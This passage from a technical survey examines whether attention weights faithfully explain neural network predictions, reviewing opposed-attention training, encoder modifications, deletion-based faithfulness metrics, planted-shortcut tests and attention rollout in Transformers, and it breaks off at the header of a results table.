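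Anemia is the one dataset where the borrowed opposed weights did as well as the original weights, scoring 0.932 against 0.931. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most of its records belong to the positive class, chronic anemia, and tend to contain a handful of telling words, which makes the original weights hard to replace. The opposed attention also stayed closer to the original on Anemia, with a JSD of 0.58, than on the other datasets, where it was above 0.61. Even equal weights scored 0.873 on Anemia, so poor weights could lower the score less.

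### What counts as opposed

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the opposed training but chose to draw few conclusions from it. The new network has to copy all the original's outputs, including its mistakes. They argue that this pushes it towards the same patterns in the data and so towards similar attention. A network trained on the correct labels might have more freedom, so Wiegreffe and Pinter's curves could understate how far attention can move.

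They also object that a high JSD doesn't distinguish a misleading heatmap from a second good one. If a review contains both "superb" and "brilliant", moving all the weight from one to the other gives the maximum JSD, and so does moving it to "the", but only the move to "the" would trouble a reader. The poor scores of the borrowed weights suggest that much of the movement on SST and IMDB was to uninformative words like "the". Tutek and Šnajder also cite work by Pruthi and colleagues, who showed that developers can train models to produce attention weights that mislead a reader.

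The results above come from tasks with a single input text. When Wen and colleagues tried opposed training on question answering and entailment, which use two texts, it did not produce different attention. This would be expected if the second text affects the output mainly through the attention weights, because a network with different weights would need another way to pass on the question. But one failed attempt with one loss function doesn't prove that no such network exists.

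Wiegreffe and Pinter left the translation experiment to future work. The closest result comes from Garg and colleagues, who trained one attention head of a Transformer to reproduce word alignments. That head's attention became very different, but the model translated about as well as before. Training Bahdanau's recurrent system with opposed attention would be a fairer comparison with the classifiers, because that system has no other heads that could compensate.

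## Changing the encoder so that attention stays tied to the words

The networks with opposed attention kept their accuracy, apparently because their encoders moved the evidence to the hidden states that received the most weight. This again suggests that attention weights are misleading in classifiers because recurrent encoders spread each word's information over many hidden states. Jain and Wallace, and Serrano and Smith, had already found that the weights reflect what drove the output more accurately without such an encoder, but a network that processes each word in isolation is usually less accurate and differs in other ways. A cleaner experiment keeps the recurrent encoder and limits how much it mixes information from different words.

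Changing the encoder this way could make the output more sensitive to the attention weights, which shuffling the weights would reveal. It could also make the weight on a word a better measure of that word's influence, which only a test involving the words themselves can show. The training objective that Moradi and colleagues used for translation certainly had the first effect, but it was unclear whether it had the second.

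### Making the hidden states differ

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, measured how alike an LSTM's hidden states are. Their measure, conicity, is the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

$$\text{conicity}(H) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \cos(h_i, \bar{h})$$

Conicity is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way. Across the datasets tested, it ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors with random directions. High conicity would explain why shuffling the attention weights in these networks changes the output so little.

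One remedy subtracts from each new hidden state the part that points in the same direction as the sum of the earlier ones. If that sum is (3, 0) and the new state is (2, 1), the network keeps only (0, 1). The other remedy, the Diversity LSTM, adds conicity to the training loss and leaves the encoder's equations unchanged.

The table compares the ordinary LSTM with the Diversity LSTM. For the "key words" column, Mohankumar and colleagues trained a second network to pick a small set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label about as well. The last column gives Pearson's correlation.

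| Dataset | Conicity | Accuracy | Attention on key words | Correlation of attention with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 → 0.20 | 81.8% → 80.0% | 35% → 62% | 0.71 → 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 → 0.08 | 89.5% → 88.5% | 47% → 76% | 0.80 → 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53 → 0.06 | 95.6% → 95.4% | 44% → 57% | 0.55 → 0.79 |
| SNLI | 0.56 → 0.12 | 78.2% → 77.0% | | 0.58 → 0.51 |
| CNN | 0.45 → 0.06 | 63.1% → 58.2% | | 0.58 → 0.75 |

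Shuffling the weights now changed the outputs considerably, and removing hidden states in order of attention changed decisions much sooner. Both results follow almost directly from making the states distinct, and neither depends on whether each state describes the word at its position. A network whose hidden state at each position described only the previous word would pass both tests, yet its heatmap would be one word off throughout, like those of Koehn and Knowles's German-to-English system.

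The figures for key words are better evidence. On SST, key words made up 24% of the sentence for the ordinary network and 17.5% for the new one, yet their share of the attention rose from 35% to 62%. On Amazon reviews, however, that share rose only from 35% to 40%, while key words grew from 16% to 24% of the text, so they got less attention relative to their number than in the ordinary network.

The ordinary LSTM also put 28.6% of its attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews, where punctuation makes up 11% of the tokens. This LSTM reads from left to right, so its hidden state at the last full stop is computed from the whole review. Weight on the full stop may correctly show which state the network used, but it doesn't show which words mattered. The Diversity LSTM put only 3.1% of its attention on punctuation. People preferred the Diversity LSTM's heatmaps for 72% of Yelp reviews, though this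 is evidence only of the heatmaps' plausibility.

The benefit was less consistent for paired texts. On SNLI, the agreement between attention and gradients fell. In question answering, removing the hidden states with the highest attention weights quickly changed even the ordinary LSTM's decisions, because it already attended to the answer words in the passage.

### Keeping each hidden state close to its word

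Hidden states can differ from one another without matching their own words. Tutek and Šnajder worked on the match directly, using single-text classifiers with a BiLSTM. They tried appending each word's embedding $e_t$ to its hidden state. They also tried "tying", which adds a penalty for the distance between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert^2$$

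In another version, the network also had to predict words hidden from it, which pushes the encoder to retain information about individual words. The table shows F1 scores (0 to 100), averaged over five runs, for networks with Bahdanau-style attention.

| Network | SST: F1 | SST: fall when weights are shuffled | IMDB: F1 | IMDB: fall when weights are shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 5.0 | 88.3 | 13.4 |
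| Embedding appended | 83.7 | 4.7 | 88.3 | 14.0 |
| Tying | 83.5 | 18.0 | 87.1 | 43.3 |
| Predicting hidden words | 82.8 | 15.6 | 87.5 | 26.5 |

The second row is the most informative. Tutek (2022), in *Extending the recurrent neural network model for improved compositional modelling*, distinguishes two faults in recurrent networks: information leaks between positions, and some of a word's information is blocked from reaching its own hidden state. Appending each word's embedding to its hidden state fixes the blocking, because the state then contains the whole embedding. But the output layer can still use the leaked information, and shuffling the attention weights hurt the network's performance no more than before.

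Another measurement supports this. Because the output layer is linear, Tutek and Šnajder could calculate what the network would predict if all the weight were on a single hidden state. In the ordinary network, the hidden states of most words in their example sentence each gave nearly the same probability as the full prediction, as in the second row of the "dull film about trains" table, but in a real network. Averaged over SST, a single state gave a probability of 0.71, where 0.5 would mean no evidence either way. Tying lowered this to 0.59. Adding the embedding to the hidden state lowered it only to 0.69, even though it increased the mutual information between words and hidden states slightly more than tying did.

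So leakage seems to be the main problem on most of the datasets. 20 Newsgroups is an exception, because appending the embedding doubled the drop caused by shuffling, from 14.1 points to 28.2.

Adding layers to the encoder lets the network mix words more, and as expected, shuffling then had less effect. On IMDB, it lowered the ordinary network's F1 by 13.4 points with one layer, 3.8 with two and 1.4 with three, while F1 without shuffling hardly changed. Tutek and Šnajder call these results preliminary. Tying also had less effect in some of the deeper networks.

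The size of a fall in F1 depends partly on which class the network predicts more often when equal weights dilute the evidence. Giving the tied IMDB network equal attention weights lowered its F1 by 56.2 points to 30.9, far below the score of about 67 for calling every review positive. The network had probably begun to label most reviews negative, which sharply lowers F1 even if accuracy stays near 50%.

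Tying makes the output sensitive to the weights and strengthens the link between each hidden state and its word, so the heatmap is more likely to be faithful. But Tutek and Šnajder did not delete words to test whether the highlighted ones drove the output. They also define the relevant words as those a human reader would pick, a standard that Jacovi and Goldberg would call plausibility. Tutek and Šnajder warn that their method is not foolproof.

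### Sparse attention with the same encoder

If leakage in the encoder is the cause, changing only the attention component should not help much. Meister and colleagues tested a popular change of this kind, sparse attention, which sets most weights to exactly zero. Their networks replace softmax with sparsemax, which picks the set of weights closest to the raw scores. For scores of 1, 0.6 and 0, softmax gives weights of 0.49, 0.33 and 0.18, while sparsemax gives 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

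They compared attention with two sets of gradient scores, one for the hidden states and one for the input words, using Kendall's τ.

| Network and dataset | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, IMDB | 0.77 | 0.98 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| BiLSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| BiLSTM, SST | 0.80 | 0.97 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
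| Transformer, IMDB | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The near-perfect agreement for the BiLSTM's hidden states is partly a result of the arithmetic, because a state with zero weight adds nothing to the sum, so its gradient is also zero. For words, agreement mostly stayed the same or fell. It rose clearly only for the BiLSTM on SST, and leave-one-out scores showed no such gain there (0.35 with softmax and 0.34 with sparsemax).

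Meister and colleagues also measured how evenly the input words influenced each hidden state, on a scale where 1 means that every word has equal influence. The BiLSTM on IMDB scored 0.71 with softmax and 0.72 with sparsemax. A sparse heatmap can therefore highlight three words whose hidden states depend on the whole review. They conclude that nobody should assume sparse attention is easier to interpret, though they note that Treviso and Martins found sparsity helpful by a different measure.

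Making attention sparser did little to tie it to the words while the encoder kept mixing information between them. This is evidence against sparse attention as a remedy, but it supports the view that the mixing is the problem.

### A score for each word in the vocabulary

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, left the encoder as it was and added a route for information about individual words. Their context vector is

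$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i \, s_{x_i} h_i$$

where $s_{x_i}$ is a learned score that depends only on the word and is the same in every text. They tested five encoders on five datasets, with little change in F1 overall. Unlike Serrano and Smith, they removed the words themselves from the text, not just their weights. The table shows their simplest version with Bahdanau-style attention.

| Words ranked by | Decisions changed by deleting the top word | Share of words deleted before the decision changes |
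|---|---|---|
| Attention | 8.4% → 7.3% | 44% → 39% |
| Attention × its gradient | 11.7% → 14.0% | 32% → 17% |

Plain attention became slightly worse at finding the single most important word, probably because a heatmap of the weights leaves out the word scores. In the formula, a word with a small weight and a large score can affect the output more than the word with the largest weight. Kobayashi and colleagues had found a similar effect with vector lengths in translation. The gradient with respect to the weight includes the score, so the combined ranking can take it into account.

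The results for the combined ranking also fit the explanation based on mixing. In the original networks, changing an LSTM's decision with this ranking required deleting 44% of the words, compared with only 17% for a network that processes each word separately. With the added scores, the figures were 20% and 15%, so most of the gap disappeared.

Some of this improvement may come from the new networks' decisions being easier to change, whichever ranking is used to choose the deletions. Chrysostomou and Aletras report that Integrated Gradients and two other methods also needed fewer deletions in most of the new networks. In their main comparison, the combined ranking did best in 40 of 50 cases, but they applied the other methods to the original networks. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the advantage comes from a better explanation and how much from decisions that are easier to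 change.

### Training attention to withstand disturbance

Tutek and Šnajder consider it an improvement when a network's output becomes more sensitive to changes in attention, because fewer alternative heatmaps then fit the same prediction. Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, aimed for the opposite. At each training step, they found a small change to the attention scores that would increase the network's loss as much as possible, then trained the BiLSTM to give the right answer despite that change.

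In the more successful of their two versions, F1 on SST rose from 79.3 to 82.2 and the correlation between attention and gradients rose from 0.65 to 0.88. The gain in correlation is uncertain, because their follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021), reports 0.85 rather than 0.65 for an ordinary network with the same F1. On IMDB, both papers report a rise in correlation from 0.79 to 0.86. Random disturbances improved F1 on SST almost as much, to 81.9, but lowered the correlation to 0.53, so better accuracy does not by itself bring attention closer to the gradients. Kitada and Iyatomi did not test the heatmaps by deleting words.

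Hu and colleagues also trained attention to be stable. Their networks' attention weights and outputs changed less under disturbance, with little or no loss of F1. Attention can be both stable and fragile because the two properties concern changes of different sizes. A tiny disturbance shouldn't change a good heatmap or the prediction, but moving most of the weight from "dull" to "trains" should change the prediction if the network relied on "dull". A classifier could meet both requirements and still highlight the wrong words if its hidden states didn't match the words at their positions.

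### Correcting the reading instead of the network

Work on current models makes use of the same assumption about hidden states. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) lists it as a premise of attention-based explanations, which require the representation at each position to still correspond to its own token in deeper layers. Retraining a large language model to make this true would be expensive, and many people who want an explanation cannot retrain the model.

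In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) learn how to interpret a language model's attention weights without changing the model. They note that simply averaging the weights across heads had proved unreliable. Instead, they remove earlier tokens from the model's input, measure how its output changes, and use the results to learn how much each attention head should count towards a token's score. The resulting scores performed about as well as methods that need many removals for every new text, and required much less computation.

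## Deleting input words and planting known answers

Deleting a word from the text makes the model recompute everything without it. This tests the word's influence through the hidden states, which zeroing or shuffling attention weights does not. Readers of a heatmap want to know whether the highlighted words drove the output, and deletion comes closer to testing that.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

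DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined two measures that later studies adopted widely. Let $m(x)$ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted class for the text $x$, and let $r$ be the highlighted words. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \text{ without } r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r \text{ alone})$$

Both probabilities after the change are for the class the model originally predicted. A high comprehensiveness score is good because it means the model loses confidence without the words, but a low sufficiency score is good because it means the words alone preserve the prediction.

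Suppose a classifier gives "a superb film with brilliant acting" a 0.95 probability (an invented figure) of being positive, and two heatmaps each highlight two words.

| Highlighted words | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability from them alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb, film | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| superb, brilliant | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.96 | −0.01 |

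The first heatmap scores well on sufficiency but badly on comprehensiveness, because "brilliant" remains in the text after the deletion. Good sufficiency is enough to support Wiegreffe and Pinter's claim that attention is *an* explanation, but Jain and Wallace demand all the evidence, which also requires high comprehensiveness.

Attention gives some weight to every word, so DeYoung and colleagues had to choose how many words to count as highlighted. They used the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% and averaged the results. Their classifier passes the text through BERT and then an LSTM, with attention on top. For the two datasets with the longest texts, BoolQ and Evidence Inference, they replaced BERT with simple word embeddings. The table shows the comprehensiveness scores.

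| Task | Attention | Gradients | LIME | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| FEVER (checking claims) | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| MultiRC (reading comprehension) | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| CoS-E (commonsense questions) | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| e-SNLI (entailment) | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.010 | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.000 |
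| Evidence Inference (clinical trials) | −0.002 | 0.046 | 0.006 | −0.001 |

Attention ranked below gradients and LIME on every task, and it was far ahead of random words only on film reviews. It did better on sufficiency, where it beat gradients on five of the seven tasks but ranked below LIME on all seven. On entailment, the words with the most attention preserved the prediction less well than random words did.

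LIME has an advantage on this test because it scores words by removing them and recording the output, which is nearly what the test does. This advantage doesn't explain why gradients also did better than attention on comprehensiveness. On six of the seven tasks, attention matched the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence better than gradients did. In this model, attention was therefore more plausible than gradients but less faithful by the comprehensiveness measure.

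### Text unlike the training data

Deleting words from a film review can leave a text like "superb brilliant", which is unlike the whole sentences the classifier was trained on. The classifier's output may then change because the input is strange, not because the missing words mattered. This problem is worst for the sufficiency test, which often keeps only a few words.

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tested a network that classified 76.68% of ImageNet photographs correctly. When they replaced a random 90% of each photograph's pixels with a uniform color, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on the altered photographs reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels therefore still held most of the information, and the original network failed mainly because it had not been trained on such pictures.

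They concluded that a fair test has to include retraining, and called their method remove-and-retrain. It replaces the top-ranked pixels in every training and test image, trains a new network from scratch and compares its accuracy with that of a network trained after random removal. They also tried it on artificial data with 4 informative features out of 16. Without retraining, even the worst possible ranking, which puts the useless features first, looked good because accuracy fell soon after they began removing features. With retraining, accuracy held until they had removed all 12 useless features.

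Redundancy is a problem for this method too. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) give the example "The movie is great. I really liked it." If a method correctly ranks "great" first, a network retrained without that word can still use "liked", so the ranking looks worthless. They therefore mask the top tenth of the words, retrain, compute a new ranking from the new network, mask another tenth, and so on. By the second round, a faithful method should find "liked".

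They plotted performance against the share of masked words and summarized each curve as

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{area between the random curve and the method's curve}}{\text{area between the random curve and performance with every word masked}}$$

A method no better than random masking scores 0%, and a method that removes everything useful in its first step would score close to 100%. The table gives the scores for the BiLSTM from Jain and Wallace's study.

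| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Gradient × input | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 16% | 8% | 28% | 38% |
| IMDB | 30% | 3% | 28% | 33% |
| Diabetes | 67% | 57% | 34% | 11% |
| Anemia | 8% | 1% | 1% | 5% |
| SNLI | 37% | 19% | −11% | −14% |
| bAbI, one supporting fact | 67% | 66% | 71% | 59% |
| bAbI, two supporting facts | 75% | 66% | 67% | 35% |
| bAbI, three supporting facts | 78% | 73% | 54% | 26% |

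Attention does far better here than on comprehensiveness. It has the highest score on five of the eight datasets, although only its lead on SNLI is clearly larger than the variation between training runs. It clearly loses on SST. On SNLI and bAbI the query comes from a second text, so these results give some support to the view that attention is a better guide in paired-text models. They are stronger evidence than the losses Vashishth and colleagues found, because this test masks particular words instead of changing only the weights.

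Part of attention's success may be an artifact of the test. The gradient methods score words by their effect on the correct label, so they tend to mask "bad" in negative reviews and leave it in positive ones. A retrained network can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. Madsen and colleagues call this class leakage, and say it can make a method look less faithful than it is. Attention weights don't depend on the correct label, so masking words by attention probably causes less leakage.

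Retraining also changes what the test measures, because each round trains a new network. The score therefore describes a type of network on a task, not one particular heatmap. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that uses only one feature when another would serve equally well. Once the first feature is removed, a retrained model switches to the second with no loss of accuracy, so a correct explanation fails the test. Repeated masking reduces this problem, but the score still doesn't measure the original model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) improved scores on images by processing the importance maps in ways that could not add information about the model, and they found that the test favored blurry maps.

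A model can also be trained in advance to handle missing words. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs about its own language model, counts a test as valid only if it uses changes that the model's training covered. The company's model learned to reconstruct text in which a mask marker replaced random tokens, so masking a token later to see what it contributed gives the model a familiar kind of input. The paper also requires the importance scores to predict the size of the resulting change within a stated tolerance.

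This standard would invalidate most deletion tests on ordinary classifiers, which seems too strict. A 179-word review without one of its adjectives is still much like other reviews, while a review cut down to two words is not. The standard is a good reason to trust small deletions more than large ones. Researchers could also mask random words while training a small classifier, but they would then be testing that classifier's heatmaps, not those of an ordinary one.

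### Words that count against the prediction

Because attention weights are never negative, a heatmap shades a word that opposes the decision the same way as one that supports it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens to the top-ranked input. They removed it and recorded the change in the probability of the predicted class:

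$$\Delta C = m(x) - m(x \text{ without the top input})$$

If the input has a positive score but $\Delta C$ is negative, removing it made the model more confident, and the explanation fails the test. The test averages over three ways of removing an input to reduce the effect of any one kind of damage: dropping it, masking it and setting its attention weight to zero.

| Ranking | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about images |
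|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of its gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of its gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

In nearly a third of the Yelp cases, the word with the most attention counted against the model's prediction. In one negative review, attention highlighted both "good service" and "horrible garbage" without distinguishing between them.

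Liu and colleagues attribute the violations mainly to the missing sign, but the third row suggests a second cause. Multiplying attention by the size of the gradient adds no information about direction, yet it halves the violations on Yelp and cuts them by three quarters on AG News. It can only do this by changing which word ranks first, so raw attention often ranks the wrong word first, in addition to leaving out its direction.

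The test ignores the size of the change, so a rise in confidence from 0.998 to 0.999 counts as a violation. Like Serrano and Smith's ranking test, it also treats every highlighted word as supporting the prediction. The 31% therefore matters less to readers who take a heatmap to show only which words had some influence.

### Planting the answer

In all these tests, researchers have to infer which words the model used. They can avoid this by building a dataset in which they know which words determine the label. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) inserted special tokens into copies of real texts and set each label according to those tokens, regardless of the rest of the text. They then trained LSTM and BERT classifiers on a mix of these copies and the original data.

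They then checked that the models had learned the shortcut. On test texts that all contained planted tokens, the classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained only on the original data scored 50%. A model that does this well must be using the planted tokens, so a faithful method should rank those tokens first.

The simplest shortcut was a single token that gave away the label. In the second kind, that token counted only if another special token was also present. In the third, the order of two tokens determined the label. Precision is the share of top-ranked tokens that are planted ones, counting one or two top tokens to match the shortcut. These are the results on IMDB:

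| Method | Classifier | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.81 |
| Gradient × input | BERT | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Length of the gradient | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Length of the gradient | BERT | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| LIME, 3,000 deletions | LSTM | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| LIME, 3,000 deletions | BERT | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

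Bastings and colleagues did not test attention, but their results affect how to interpret the studies that compared attention with gradients. They found that in an LSTM, gradient × input is reliable when one word decides the label, but much less reliable when a word's meaning depends on another word. Jain and Wallace used the absolute value of this measure. Attention's disagreement with gradient × input is therefore good evidence against attention only in the simplest cases.

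Zhou and colleagues did include attention in a similar test. They assigned labels at random, which made the original content useless for predicting them, then changed the inputs to reveal the new labels. They found deficiencies in the methods they tested and recommend that developers check any new method against a planted answer before using it. Madsen and colleagues point out that planted answers also have a limit, because a model may behave quite differently on texts without an artificial clue.

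Amini and Kosseim (2022), in *How (Un)Faithful is Attention?*, used planted words for a different purpose, to check a measure they call AtteFa. The measure itself deletes nothing. Like Wiegreffe and Pinter, they train an opposed network that imitates the original's outputs with different attention. They then divide the change in output by the change in attention, after scaling each by its maximum:

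$$\text{AtteFa} = \min\left(\frac{\mathrm{TVD}/0.5}{\mathrm{JSD}/0.693},\; 1\right)$$

The maximum TVD is 0.5 here because it is computed from a single output probability. A score near 0 means attention could change almost completely with little effect on the output. The artificial texts contain 50 to 100 tokens. A few are sentiment words that match the label, and the rest are copies of the word "something".

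| Data | AtteFa, word-by-word network | AtteFa, LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| One sentiment word per text | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| Two sentiment words | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| A quarter of the tokens | 0.27 | 0.001 |
| Every token | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| IMDB | 0.38 | 0.08 |
| Diabetes | 0.29 | 0.04 |

The first row is the most telling. Only one word in the text carries any information, yet an LSTM can put nearly all its attention elsewhere and still give almost the same outputs. Its encoder must have carried the evidence to other positions, since no other word could supply it. The word-by-word network can't do this. (The paper's text says that outputs changed less in the word-by-word networks, but its table shows that they changed more, as the higher scores require.)

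Tutek and Šnajder's objection to opposed training can also be raised against AtteFa as a measure of faithfulness. When every token is a sentiment word, any heatmap highlights good evidence, but the score is close to zero. Amini and Kosseim don't report whether the original LSTM put its weight on the planted word. If it did, its heatmap was right despite the low score.

An AtteFa around 0.5 can arise even if the opposed network ignores the text and always gives the same probability. Such a network has a TVD of about 0.25 from a confident classifier on balanced data, which gives an AtteFa of 0.5 if its attention is completely different. The result for two sentiment words may therefore mean only that the opposed network failed to learn the task.

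### Thousands of possible outputs

In translation, the results of deletion are hard to interpret for the same reason as those of altering attention weights: the vocabulary is large, so probability can move from "accessible" to "available" with little change in meaning. Each output word also needs its own ranking and deletions, and the model can still use the words it has already written unless the researcher removes some of them too. Retraining on reduced texts is awkward because the words to remove differ at every step.

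Sufficiency is especially difficult to test in translation. While a review classifier given only "superb" can still choose between two labels, a translation system given one source word has to choose among thousands of words with almost no context. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Neural Machine Translation*, found that such predictions were too poor to reliably separate good explanation methods from bad ones.

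They therefore trained new networks to predict the translation system's output from the selected words alone. In the main test, each explanation method picks one source word and one word from the translation so far. The score is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log probability that the new network assigns to the system's chosen word. A perplexity of 10 means the new network is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 10 words, so lower is better. The table covers Transformers translating into English.

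| Source language and predictor | Blanking out words | Gradient size | Attention | Gradient × embedding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German (small dataset), original system | 54.3 | 193.4 | 196.9 | 13,400 |
| German (small dataset), new network | 5.5 | 10.7 | 13.8 | 119.5 |
| Chinese (large dataset), new network | 7.7 | 16.5 | 27.3 | 263.5 |
| French (large dataset), new network | 4.1 | 11.8 | 41.1 | 163.7 |

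The vocabulary for the small German dataset has 8,876 entries, so two words chosen by attention narrow the choice a lot. Still, on all six datasets, attention came third of the four methods, and blanking out one word at a time came first.

Some of that gap may arise because the other three methods rank words after the system has chosen its output, whereas a decoder computes its attention beforehand. The words those methods select can therefore reveal something about the output. The test also shares a weakness with remove-and-retrain: it measures whether the selected words contain enough information for a new network, but the original system may have used other words.

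This score covers every output word, while alignment error skips words that human annotators linked to nothing in the source. Those made up between 5% and 9% of the target words in the test sets and included "as a result of" in one sentence. The two measures can also disagree. On the large Chinese dataset, attention matched human alignments better than gradient size did, with an error of 42.1% against 49.3%, but the words it picked out predicted the system's output less well.

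Li and colleagues also tested a recurrent system like Bahdanau's, but they could not score its attention. That system has attention weights only over the source sentence, so the researchers could not use them to pick a word from the translation so far.

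## Attention in Transformers and large language models with many heads

Most of the classifiers discussed so far had one attention component, and its weighted sum went almost directly to the output layer. A large language model has hundreds of these components. Llama-3.2-3B, one of the models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), has 28 layers with 24 attention heads each, so it computes 672 attention distributions over the preceding text for every token it writes. Anyone drawing a heatmap must pick one head or combine many.

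The heads also share the work with other parts of the network, as Rola (2026) explains in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*. If $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, a layer with $H$ heads computes

$$x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_j \alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\, x_j W_h^V W_h^O$$

and then applies normalization and a small network that processes each position separately. The trained matrices $W_h^V$ and $W_h^O$ determine what head $h$ takes from position $j$ and how it adds this to position $i$.

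The first term is the residual connection, which carries $x_i$ forward whatever the attention weights are. It resembles the bypass in Rocktäschel and colleagues' entailment model, but is repeated in every layer. The vectors $x_j$ cause a second difficulty. Each one represents a single token in the first layer, but by the tenth it contains information that nine layers of attention have added from other positions. The encoder in a BiLSTM classifier did this mixing before attention began, but in a Transformer the attention in the lower layers does it. A heatmap of an upper layer therefore shows weights on vectors that already combine information from different tokens.

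### Classification by writing a label

A language model can classify a review with the same output layer it would use to choose the next word of a translation. In *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), the prompt contains an instruction to classify the sentiment, followed by the text and then "Sentiment:". The model writes the label as its next token. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) explains such a decision by scoring the input words for their effect on the logit of "Negative".

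When a large language model classifies a review, the query comes from the last position of the prompt, which has by then drawn on both the instruction and the review. In earlier classifiers, the query was a learned vector that stayed the same for every review. One model now handles both classification and sequence-to-sequence tasks with the same heads, so the old division between the two no longer matches a difference in architecture.

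The evidence for a sentiment label, which is a single decision, may be spread over a whole review, while each of the many outputs in a translation or a factual answer may depend on only a few places in the input. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a football report and a question about a kicker's shortest field goal. The number in the answer, "21 yards", comes from one place in the report, although the model also needed the distances 27 and 25 to identify 21 as the shortest. They observe that a language model often relies on only a small part of its context for a given passage. The difference between the tasks isn't absolute, since one word can determine a review's sentiment and one sentence can summarize an entire article.

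### Tracing attention back to the words

*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposed attention rollout, a way to trace the weights in upper layers back to the input. The method treats each weight as the share of a vector that comes from one position in the layer below. Multiplying the weights along a path gives the share that travels by that path, and adding the shares for all paths from a word gives that word's total.

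They average the heads in each layer to get one attention matrix, $A^{(l)}$. To represent the residual connection, they then average this matrix with the identity matrix $I$, in which every position copies only itself:

$$\hat{A}^{(l)} = 0.5\,A^{(l)} + 0.5\,I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{(L)} \cdots \hat{A}^{(2)} \hat{A}^{(1)}$$

In an invented example, a two-layer classifier reads "dull film" with a marker token in front, and its output layer uses only the marker's final vector.

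| Position doing the attending | Weights on marker, "dull", "film" | After adding the residual connection |
|---|---|---|
| Marker, layer 1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.55, 0.40, 0.05 |
| "dull", layer 1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.90, 0.05 |
| "film", layer 1 | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.05, 0.40, 0.55 |
| Marker, layer 2 | 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.55, 0.05, 0.40 |

A heatmap of the second layer would highlight "film", with a weight of 0.8. But "dull" can reach the marker's final vector by three paths: through the marker's own position, through the position of "dull" and through the position of "film". *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) writes out the same kind of sum for a network with two layers. Here it is

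$$0.55 \times 0.40 + 0.05 \times 0.90 + 0.40 \times 0.40 = 0.425$$

The same calculation gives 0.25 for "film" and 0.325 for the marker. Rollout ranks "dull" first because the vector at "film" already included much of the vector at "dull".

Abnar and Zuidema also tried attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and a word's score is the largest total flow between the word and the final vector.

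They tested both methods on a small Transformer with six layers of eight heads, which predicted whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". The network was right 96% of the time. In 2,000 sentences, they replaced one word at a time with a token for unknown words, recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, and compared these changes with the attention scores. The table gives the average Spearman correlations.

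| Scores | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
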